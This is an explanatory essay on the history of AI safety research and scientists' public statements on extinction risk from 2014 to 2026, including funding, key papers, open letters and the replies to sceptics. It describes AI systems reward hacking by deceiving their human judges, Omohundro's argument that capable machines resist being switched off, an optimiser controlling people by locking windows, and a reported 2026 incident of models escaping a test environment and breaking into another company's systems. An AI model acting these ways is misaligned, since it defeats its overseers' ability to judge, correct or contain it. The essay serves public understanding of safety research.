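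Most of the agenda would be useful even if machines never came close to human ability. For the long-term part, Russell and his colleagues asked readers to accept only that there was a non-negligible chance of human-level AI in the foreseeable future. They pointed out that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth a modest premium even though most houses never burn down.

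The comparison with insurance holds for the probability, but an insurance company promises to pay a known sum, and nobody could promise that early safety research would reduce the danger. People who thought human-level AI was too distant to study usefully therefore still had a serious objection. Even so, the case for early research was much easier to accept than Tallinn's remark in the taxi, and more than 8,000 people had signed the letter by the time the agenda was published.

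### The first grants

On 15 January 2015, FLI announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research. Musk cited the leading AI researchers who had called safety important: "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M". He had warned about AI the year before, so the letter probably did more to show him that there were researchers he could fund than to convince him. According to CSER (2015), most of the money was for technical work on AI, and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy.

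FLI chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, puts the total at about $7 million over up to three years, with another $4 million held back for the most promising areas. Three projects tried to make AI systems learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour. Heather Roff studied how people could keep meaningful control of weapons. Manuela Veloso, a past president of AAAI, worked on systems that explain their decisions. Dietterich, AAAI's president at the time, worked on programs that detect situations their designers never anticipated. Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, also won a grant.

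Institutes that were already worried about extinction also received money. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports a grant of £1 million (about $1.5 million at the time) to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, roughly a fifth of the total. The other 36 projects received an average of about $150,000. MIRI won a grant, and AI Impacts received $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected this money to help pay for one part-time researcher. A year later Grace helped lead the large survey of machine learning researchers.

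Musk paid for most of the grants. The Open Philanthropy Project, by its own account a creation of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, had named AI a priority in March 2015. It added $1,186,000 when it found that FLI would otherwise have to turn down strong proposals. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the competition as the first to explicitly fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. The Open Philanthropy Project hoped that the academics who took part would stay in the field, so it cared about whether applicants found the process worthwhile as well as about the research.

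It also acknowledged faults in the competition. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because the grants were too small to be worth the effort. This may be why deep learning was under-represented among the winners, a serious gap since deep learning had produced most of the progress that made people take the subject seriously.

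The same page discloses personal ties within what was still a small circle. Daniel Dewey, who helped to run the competition for FLI, was a friend and former colleague of a GiveWell analyst involved in the decision. MIRI had submitted two proposals; its former director now worked for GiveWell, and its current director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. The growing number of organisations therefore partly reflected the same group of people in new roles, though these connections do not show that anyone made a bad decision.

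### OpenAI and the Berkeley centre

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs and Sutskever as research director. Its founders announced pledges of $1 billion, more than a hundred times the value of the FLI grants. (OpenAI later wrote that, as a non-profit, it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others.)

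Altman had written that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an email later made public in a lawsuit, he told Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did so first. OpenAI intended to build a powerful machine itself, whereas the older institutes had hoped to solve the safety problem before anyone built one. If Altman was right that development could not be stopped, having a careful laboratory in the lead might make AI safer. But a new competitor would also give every other laboratory a reason to hurry, which could increase the danger.

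Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. One of its first results addresses the problem posed by Omohundro's chess robot, which has a reason to resist being unplugged. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues wrote in 2016, shows that a robot can have a reason not to disable its off switch if it is unsure what people want.

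Suppose that a household robot is considering an action. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the robot switches itself off, the value is 0. If it instead proposes the action and waits, the owner will allow a good action and switch the robot off before a bad one, which gives

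0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does better by waiting, because the owner knows something that it does not.

The result holds only if the robot is uncertain about the action's value and the owner judges fairly well. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting. If the owner makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, the value of waiting falls from 6 to 2, and the robot might as well act at once. The calculation shows that a machine that maximises expected value need not resist being switched off, but it does not show how to build a safe machine.

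### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which helped fill the gap in deep learning. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, had advised Open Philanthropy on the FLI applications and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Two co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico. *Concrete Problems* is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers did not intend, and it illustrates all five of its problems with a robot that cleans an office.

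The first problem is *negative side effects*. A robot that gets points only for a clean floor may knock over a vase in its shortest path. The designer could subtract points for every change the robot makes to its surroundings, but a robot rewarded for keeping the room the same might try to stop people from moving the furniture.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If the robot loses points whenever it sees a mess, it can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. That December, OpenAI described a real case in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats along the way.

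*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a system when people do not have time to check everything it does. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a dropped mobile phone, but it cannot ask about every object on the floor. It needs to learn from a few answers and work out which questions are worth asking.

A learning system also has to try things, which raises the problem of *safe exploration*. The robot may experiment with different ways to mop, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. In a common method of reinforcement learning, the system occasionally takes a random action, for example about one time in a hundred. In a real building, one such action could be enough to cause a disaster.

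The last problem is *distributional shift*, which arises when a system operates in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Behaviour that is harmless in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. The system should detect unfamiliar conditions and become more cautious, but neural networks often give a wrong answer with high confidence. Dietterich's FLI project addressed much the same problem.

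Amodei and colleagues wrote that researchers could discuss accidents without invoking extreme scenarios involving superintelligence, and that invoking them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. This opened the subject to many more people, because even a researcher who thought Bostrom was completely wrong could want to prevent accidents such as a robot breaking a vase. The problems also suited the ordinary methods of machine learning, since researchers could build a small simulated world, run a program in it and count the accidents. Four of the six authors worked at Google or OpenAI, so a young researcher could take up the subject without seeming to leave the mainstream.

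The drawback was that someone could solve all five problems for a cleaning robot and still learn little about a machine that understands its overseers well enough to deceive them. People who feared extinction had to hope that the solutions would also work on far more capable systems, which the paper could not establish.

An early test came in June 2017, when Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others from OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning from human preferences. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and chooses the better one. A neural network learns to give each clip a score *r*, so that the predicted chance of the person preferring clip A to clip B is

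1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

A lead of two points means an 88% chance. The program then uses reinforcement learning to get higher scores. With about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for one.

OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT, so the work on scalable oversight has had large practical effects. But the first experiments produced a new case of reward hacking. A simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the person judging the clips thought it had succeeded.

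## What did scientists' public statements say, and how has their wording changed?

In May 2014, four scientists wrote in a British newspaper that creating AI might be the last event in human history. Eight months later, at least three of them backed an open letter on AI safety that left out this warning, and thousands of people signed the letter. In 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that used the word "extinction". More than a thousand employees of such companies published their own statement in 2026, which avoided the word.

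| Date | Text | Request | Worst outcome named | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Newspaper article | Serious thought about the risks | AI as the last event in human history | 4 authors |
| January 2015 | Open letter on AI research | More research on making AI "robust and beneficial" | "Potential pitfalls" | 11,251 by September 2026 |
| July 2015 | Open letter on autonomous weapons | A ban on some weapons | An arms race and ethnic killing | Over 12,700 at launch |
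| January 2017 | Asilomar Principles | Precautions in proportion to the risks | "Catastrophic or existential risks" | 5,720 by 2023 |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI risk | Priority for the problem | Extinction | Hundreds at launch |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | A conditional ban | Extinction, in the introduction | Over 134,000 by September 2026 |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools for slowing AI development | AI that people cannot understand or control | 1,324 by early August |

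### A newspaper article in 2014

Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in the Independent on 1 May 2014 that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Russell was the only AI researcher among the four. Their article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, appeared while *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, was in cinemas.

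They expected autonomous weapons first, then economic upheaval. For the longer term, they saw no physical law that would stop matter from computing better than a human brain does, and they repeated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. They wrote that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity's response to AI with hearing that an alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades and replying that we would leave the lights on.

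The article gives no probability and no date, and the authors asked readers only to consider what they themselves could do. They complained that little serious research took place outside four non-profit institutes. Tegmark had just helped to found one of these and Hawking was an adviser to another, so they were partly appealing for support for institutes they were involved in.

### The open letter of January 2015

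FLI published its open letter on 11 January 2015, a week after the Puerto Rico meeting. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) attributed it to top researchers from industry and universities. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first to sign.

Part of the letter comes almost word for word from the newspaper article. Both texts state that everything civilisation has to offer "is a product of human intelligence", then express the hope that AI might help to end disease and poverty (and, in the article, war). The article follows this with the warning about the last event in human history, whereas the letter follows it with a call for research on how to enjoy the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". "Pitfalls" is the letter's strongest word for anything that might go wrong, and the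 words "risk", "danger" and "extinction" do not appear.

The letter's request was equally mild. Signatories recommended more research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and did not ask for regulation, a slowdown or limits on what laboratories could build. AI Magazine printed the letter that December and listed Russell and nine others as authors, but these are just the first ten names on the list of signatories. Tegmark is the letter's contact for questions.

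Russell and colleagues discussed the danger more directly in the research agenda attached to the letter. They cited Omohundro's argument that machines will resist being switched off. They asked for work on *corrigible* systems, which let people correct or deactivate them, and on "containers" for AI that might do harm outside them. They also described a difficulty with machines that rewrite themselves. Such a machine might try to prove that its next version will behave well. If the next version reasons by the same rules, the proof must show that those rules are reliable. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the obvious kind of proof is unavailable.

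These are the concerns of people who take an intelligence explosion seriously, but the agenda never mentions extinction. The closest it comes is a quotation from Stanford's hundred-year study about whether superintelligent systems might one day "threaten humanity". Some critics still called the agenda "anti-AI", a label Russell and his co-authors rejected.

### What a signature can show

The wording was mild enough that people who disagreed completely about extinction could sign. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed, as did Oren Etzioni, who according to Selman had stayed sceptical, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later one of the best-known opponents of the idea that AI threatens humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who changed their minds about the danger years later, also signed. It is therefore almost impossible to tell from a signature whether that person feared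 extinction in 2015.

Softening a statement to gain signatures makes each signature weaker evidence that the signer is worried about extinction. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 researchers receive a mild letter, and that half of them think AI could plausibly end humanity. If 90% of the worried half and 60% of the others sign, the letter gets 450 + 300 = 750 signatures. Worried researchers account for 60% of these, only slightly more than their 50% share of the whole group. If the letter instead mentioned extinction explicitly, and 50% of the worried half and 2% of the others signed, it would get only 250 + 10 = 260 signatures, but 96% would come from worried researchers.

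The 2015 signatories also had other reasons to sign. They were asking for more research in their own field, and four days after the letter came out, Musk promised $10 million for such research. The signatories also included people from outside the field. AI Magazine printed the letter, by Russell and colleagues, with an editor's note that puts the total at nearly 7,000 signatures, "including many AAAI Fellows", but doesn't include the number of signatories who worked on AI.

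The letter is better evidence of what researchers were willing to support in public. In 2009 the AAAI panel had advised them to reassure people that loss of control was unlikely. Six years later AAAI's president, both chairs of that panel and the heads of several industrial laboratories signed the letter, which endorsed making AI safe as a proper subject for research. They could sign it without changing their minds about how likely loss of control was, and the letter describes itself as continuing the panel's work.

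### Weapons, a different danger

On 28 July 2015, Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, presented a second letter at the IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 from others. Fourteen signatories were current or past presidents of professional societies in the field.

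The letter concerned weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, such as a small armed drone that searches for people who match a description. Signatories thought such weapons were years away rather than decades. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so once a major power started to build them, they would become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators. The letter mentioned assassinations and the killing of a particular ethnic group, which would be terrible crimes but would not threaten the whole species.

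The danger also had a different cause, since an armed drone that does exactly what a dictator wants is not out of control in Omohundro's sense. A ban would do little about a superintelligence with badly chosen goals, and a researcher who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could readily support the ban. The combined number of signatures on the two letters is therefore not a sound measure of concern about extinction.

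Researchers asked for much more in July than in January. In January they had asked only for research on machines beyond human ability, but in July they wanted governments to prohibit a weapon that was easy to picture. This made sense for people who were sure the weapon was dangerous but divided about the danger from such machines.

### The Asilomar Principles

FLI held its next large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. The organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers shared a view of how to manage the technology. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the process. The organisers collected opinions from earlier reports, condensed them into a list of principles, and sent the list to participants before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing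 several competing versions of one. All the participants then voted on every version, and the organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

The procedure was a filter for statements that hardly anyone at the meeting would reject. It did not establish that 90% of the participants accepted the whole list. If each principle had exactly 90% support and objections were independent of each other, the share who accepted all of them would be

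0.9²³ ≈ 0.09,

or 9%. In reality the same people probably objected to several principles, which would make the share higher, but the published account does not give the individual votes. The voters were also guests of an institute founded to reduce extreme risks.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), eighteen principles concern research, ethics and values, including privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons, and the last five concern the longer term. Principle 21 is that the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", require planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Another is that self-improving or self-copying AI requires strict safety measures. This wording was a large change from the "pitfalls" of 2015, but many people were still willing to sign. CSER reported more than 1,500 signatures by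 the end of the month.

But scientists could vote for number 21 without thinking that the risk is large. Expected impact normally means the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. With 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% would count 75 million expected deaths and want an enormous effort, while someone who put it at one in a billion would count between seven and eight and want almost none.

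Signatories' comments show that they read the principles differently. Under Principle 19, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI without a consensus. Dan Weld of the University of Washington, who had also signed the 2015 letter, agreed with this as a scientist but disliked the hint that superhuman AI might come soon. He called worrying about that a distraction from bigger problems, and was more concerned about job losses, or about a terrorist programming an AI to kill, than about an AI deciding to kill by itself. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on computer security, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the principle. He argued that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers plan for the worst case. Bengio chose to comment on shared prosperity because he thought the greatest danger was people using AI irresponsibly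 or maliciously.

FLI used the word "others" for signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles who were not AI or robotics researchers, and its web page let any visitor add a name. California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution that quotes the principles, calls this group "leaders in government, industry, and academia". It counts 3,923 of them, along with 1,797 AI and robotics researchers.

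### Extinction in 2023 and a proposed ban in 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in California, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" deserves the same worldwide attention as dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. TIME reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed it, along with Hinton and hundreds of other scientists and experts.

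The May statement is far more informative about its signers' views than the 2015 letter, because a person who considers extinction from AI impossible could hardly sign it. Signers could still disagree widely about the probability, since even a 0.5% chance might justify a global priority, as a 50% chance would. The statement's brevity helped it gain signatures, because every additional sentence would have given someone a reason to refuse. Signing it required agreement only about the importance of the problem, whereas a letter from FLI two months earlier had required agreement about a remedy, which was for all laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months.

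The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) says the statement was meant to make such concerns easier to voice and to create "common knowledge", which means that everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. Ten researchers may each worry in private but keep quiet because they expect the other nine to laugh. An anonymous survey would show them that colleagues share the worry, but a public list of signatories also shows which colleagues they can safely discuss it with. A signature can therefore change readers' behaviour, whatever it proves about the signatory.

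In October 2025, FLI went further and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support. The introduction lists several concerns, the last of which is human extinction. Hinton and Bengio signed, but the three company heads who had signed in 2023 did not. AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* concludes that leaders in AI widely agree on taking the risk seriously, at least through research, but that only some of them want bans. It adds that the companies' disagreement is perhaps unsurprising.

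By September 2026, the Future of Life Institute had counted more than 134,000 signatures on the 2025 statement, twelve times as many as on its letter of January 2015. Most of these signatories are not scientists, so the total is evidence of public feeling. The absence of researchers who signed in 2023 but not in 2025 is more useful for judging scientific opinion. It suggests that far more researchers agreed about the danger than about what anyone should give up because of it.

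### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others published the next major statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

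This describes an intelligence explosion followed by loss of control, in the terms used since Good and Vinge. The statement does not say what would happen next. Its request is also cautious, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, a CNN report (Gold, 2026), described the signatories as urging the government to slow AI down, which is more than they had asked for. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many signatories did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

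The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. In a 2017 comment on the Asilomar Principles, Dragan had said that robots would not revolt, but would optimise whatever people told them to. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list, recorded 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later.

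Unlike most open letters, this one allows a rough estimate of the share of each workforce that signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a count from the evening of the launch, with workforce sizes estimated from LinkedIn profiles.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
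| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The shares may look small partly because the workforce figures presumably include sales staff, lawyers and others who may never have considered signing, and because the count covers a single day. Not signing is also hard to interpret, since an employee may have disagreed, been on holiday or worried about annoying a manager.

Mowshowitz thought the text went about as far as it could without losing important signatories. He praised the decisions to ask for preparation instead of action, to write "pace" where others had written "pause", and not to spell out the threat to human survival. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, objected to them. The opening line states that a much better future is possible but "not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts were arguing over whether AI had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers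 disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He also thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean the recent break-ins, while signatories could take it to mean machines that replace humanity.

The signatories' comments support Soares on this last point. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A third colleague signed but stressed that he opposed stopping. As in 2015, people with very different fears had signed the same carefully worded text. But even the mildest position in the group now included the view that governments should be able to slow the whole industry.

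### Numbers from individuals

None of the statements above contains a probability. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

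Hinton also reportedly put the chance at about 10% within a decade. If so, he had become more worried since December 2024, when he put it at 10% to 20% within thirty years. If the yearly risk were constant, that earlier estimate would be about 3% to 7% per decade.

These estimates are much higher than the 5% by 2100 that participants gave at Oxford in 2008, and cover a far shorter period. But each is one person's judgement, and people who work on AI safety were probably worried about it before they took the job. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, several experts complained that the predictions lacked detail. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could disprove. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University wanted a chain of physical evidence before anyone based laws on such claims.

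Soares replied that the details don't matter, because a machine that improved itself far beyond human ability would find methods nobody had thought of. This is reasonable but incomplete. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing a single move in advance, but the beginner knows that the grandmaster exists and wants to win. A figure of 10% within a decade also depends on when such a machine will exist and what goals it will have, and Soares's reply doesn't address either question.

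### Are the warnings advertisements?

By 2026 many of the people warning about extinction worked for companies that sold AI. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio argued that such warnings can also promote the technology, because they imply that it is extraordinarily powerful. The Los Angeles Times mentions a second suspicion, that the largest companies want regulation because it would hinder new competitors.

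Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing trick, according to *La alarmante carta que firmaron más de 1300 empleados de la IA*, an Argentine report in El Destape. He had just left Anthropic and was accusing both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, so he was unlikely to be promoting either company. Stronger evidence against a sales motive is that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hawking gave the same warning when they had no AI product to sell, and that in 2015 critics accused the researchers who took it up of being against AI. A sales motive can't explain how the idea began, although it might help to explain why companies later repeated it.

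The two suspicions also fit some statements better than others. A company that wanted publicity without giving anything up would like the 2023 sentence, which is dramatic and makes no specific demand. The 2025 statement would be a very poor advertisement, because it calls for a ban on what the companies are trying to build, and their leaders did not sign it. "Pacing the Frontier" is harder to judge. A slowdown at the frontier would restrict the leading companies more than small ones, but it could also protect their lead over their closest rivals, and each would lose less by slowing down with the others than by stopping alone.

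Even if a company were proven to be giving the warning to increase sales, the warning could still be true. But its statements would deserve less weight, and its actions against its commercial interest would deserve more. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI temporarily paused the training of a powerful model. The company lost time in a competitive market, so the pause is better evidence of real concern than a signature, although OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure by then.

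## What reasons did sceptical AI researchers give, and how were they answered?

While thousands of people signed letters about making AI safe, several prominent AI researchers told the public not to worry about extinction. Andrew Ng thought the danger was too distant to study, Yann LeCun thought machines would not want to take over, and Oren Etzioni polled his colleagues to show that few expected superintelligence soon. Stuart Russell answered nearly all of their objections. Events since 2025 have weakened several of these objections, but it is still unclear how a computer program would kill everyone.

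### Russell's argument

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that the fear of intelligent machines had more in common with religion than with engineering. He compared the imagined superintelligence to a deity that runs the world and keeps people in terrified awe. The website Edge published his talk and invited replies, and Russell briefly set out the case for concern in his reply.

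Russell replied that his concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*). A high-quality decision is one with a high expected value under the objective people have given the machine. Human values are very hard to pin down, so the objective will probably leave something out. Russell combined this with Omohundro's point that a capable machine will protect itself and gather resources.

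Russell then argued that a system optimising an objective will often push the variables left out of that objective to extreme values, and that people may care a great deal about one of them.

For example, a program manages a farm of 100 hectares, with *w* hectares of wheat and *f* hectares of woodland. Its instructions are to grow as much wheat as possible. The farmer also likes her woodland, so the farm's real value to her is

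*w* + 10√*f*.

She starts with 16 hectares of woodland, so the farm's value to her is 84 + 40 = 124. The program clears all the woodland because the trees take up land that could grow wheat. The harvest grows by 19%, but the farm's value to her falls to 100.

A less capable program would have done less harm with the same faulty instruction. If it had managed to clear only four hectares, the value would have fallen to about 122.6, because the farmer hardly misses the first few hectares. Most of the loss comes from clearing the last trees.

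Russell wrote "often", and the qualification matters. The program clears the trees because they compete with wheat for land, but it has no reason to repaint the barn, since the colour doesn't affect the harvest. On the other hand, a modest target can also cause trouble, as *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out. Suppose that a program must keep a variable *v*, such as the temperature of a room, at 15 degrees, and that its penalty is (*v* − 15)². The expected penalty is

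(average of *v* − 15)² + variance of *v*.

If people opening windows make the room 14 degrees half the time and 16 degrees the other half, the average is exactly the target of 15, but the expected penalty is 1. The program could remove the penalty by locking the windows. A machine can therefore do better at even an ordinary goal by controlling what people do.

Russell saw hope of solving the problem. In a short essay for Edge, he proposed that machines learn human values by watching people. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning can learn that the owner values coffee, without wanting any itself. Machines would have plenty of evidence, since most of what people have written or filmed concerns what people do and how others feel about it. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the problem before they sell robots for the home. But people are inconsistent and weak-willed,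 and Russell admitted that nobody yet knew how much a small error about their values would matter in a very capable machine.

### "Overpopulation on the planet Mars"

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil because he did not yet know how to do so productively. He compared the problem to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars" and said either might become a real problem in hundreds or thousands of years.

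Fortune (2016) reports that he had no objection to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it". He had already been on one. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists both Ng and Etzioni as members of the 2008–09 panel, and Ng is in the group photograph from Asilomar.

Ng had technical reasons for thinking human-level AI was distant. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he wrote that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples people have labelled, and that the supply of such examples was limited. He also told Splinter that translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, which nobody knew how to copy.

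*Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) was an early reply to this kind of objection. Its two writers expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but they called for research because they thought that making such machines safe would take several decades, as with climate change. Russell made the same point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), writing that if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act. He also disliked the comparison with Mars, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

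These replies answer Ng only if superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he expected. If it were 300 years away, even a fifty-year research programme could safely wait. There was good reason to think it might come sooner, because the most cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050.

Ng's remark about productive work was harder to answer, because in 2015 nobody knew how a superintelligence would be built, whereas astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Some of the research that followed was still useful, such as the method for learning from human preferences that later helped to train ChatGPT.

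Ng's reasons for expecting a long wait have not held up well. He hoped for progress in learning from unlabelled data but could not say when it would come, and today's language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" thought in 2026 that automated AI research might be close. They may be wrong, but it is no longer safe to postpone research on the assumption that the wait will be "hundreds of years".

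### Is superintelligence possible at all?

Some sceptics went further than Ng. In 2016 the first panel of Stanford's hundred-year study reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* that it saw no imminent threat to humanity. Russell quoted the panel's statement that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible", and compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The panel gave no argument for the claim, and Russell suspected that its members were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as an attack.

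Russell also believed that serious AI researchers had never before said in public that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. The opinion itself was older, since many of those who voted at Dartmouth in 2006 had answered "never". He may have read too much into the sentence, because someone could think a race of robots like those in films impossible and still expect a very capable computer program.

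In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows on behalf of Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Fellows are researchers whom AAAI honours for long and significant contributions. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked them, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows replied, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages for their answers.

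| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 92.5% of the respondents as agreeing with him.

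In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that Etzioni had not asked about a threat in his poll. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the highly cited authors who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni had also used Russell's own answer to the poll, "more than 25 years", as evidence that Russell was not worried. Russell and Dafoe pointed out that by the same reasoning people should ignore climate change, since its worst effects are also decades away.

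Dafoe and Russell were right about this, and the form of the question made the poll even less informative. A Fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 60% chance of a later date would probably have ticked "more than 25 years", although a 40% chance is a strong reason to prepare. But Dafoe and Russell overstated their case when they suggested that the headline could have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, because respondents could give a date without being certain that it would happen. The 20 people who answered "never" also had a consistent reason not to worry, which an argument about distant dates does not address.

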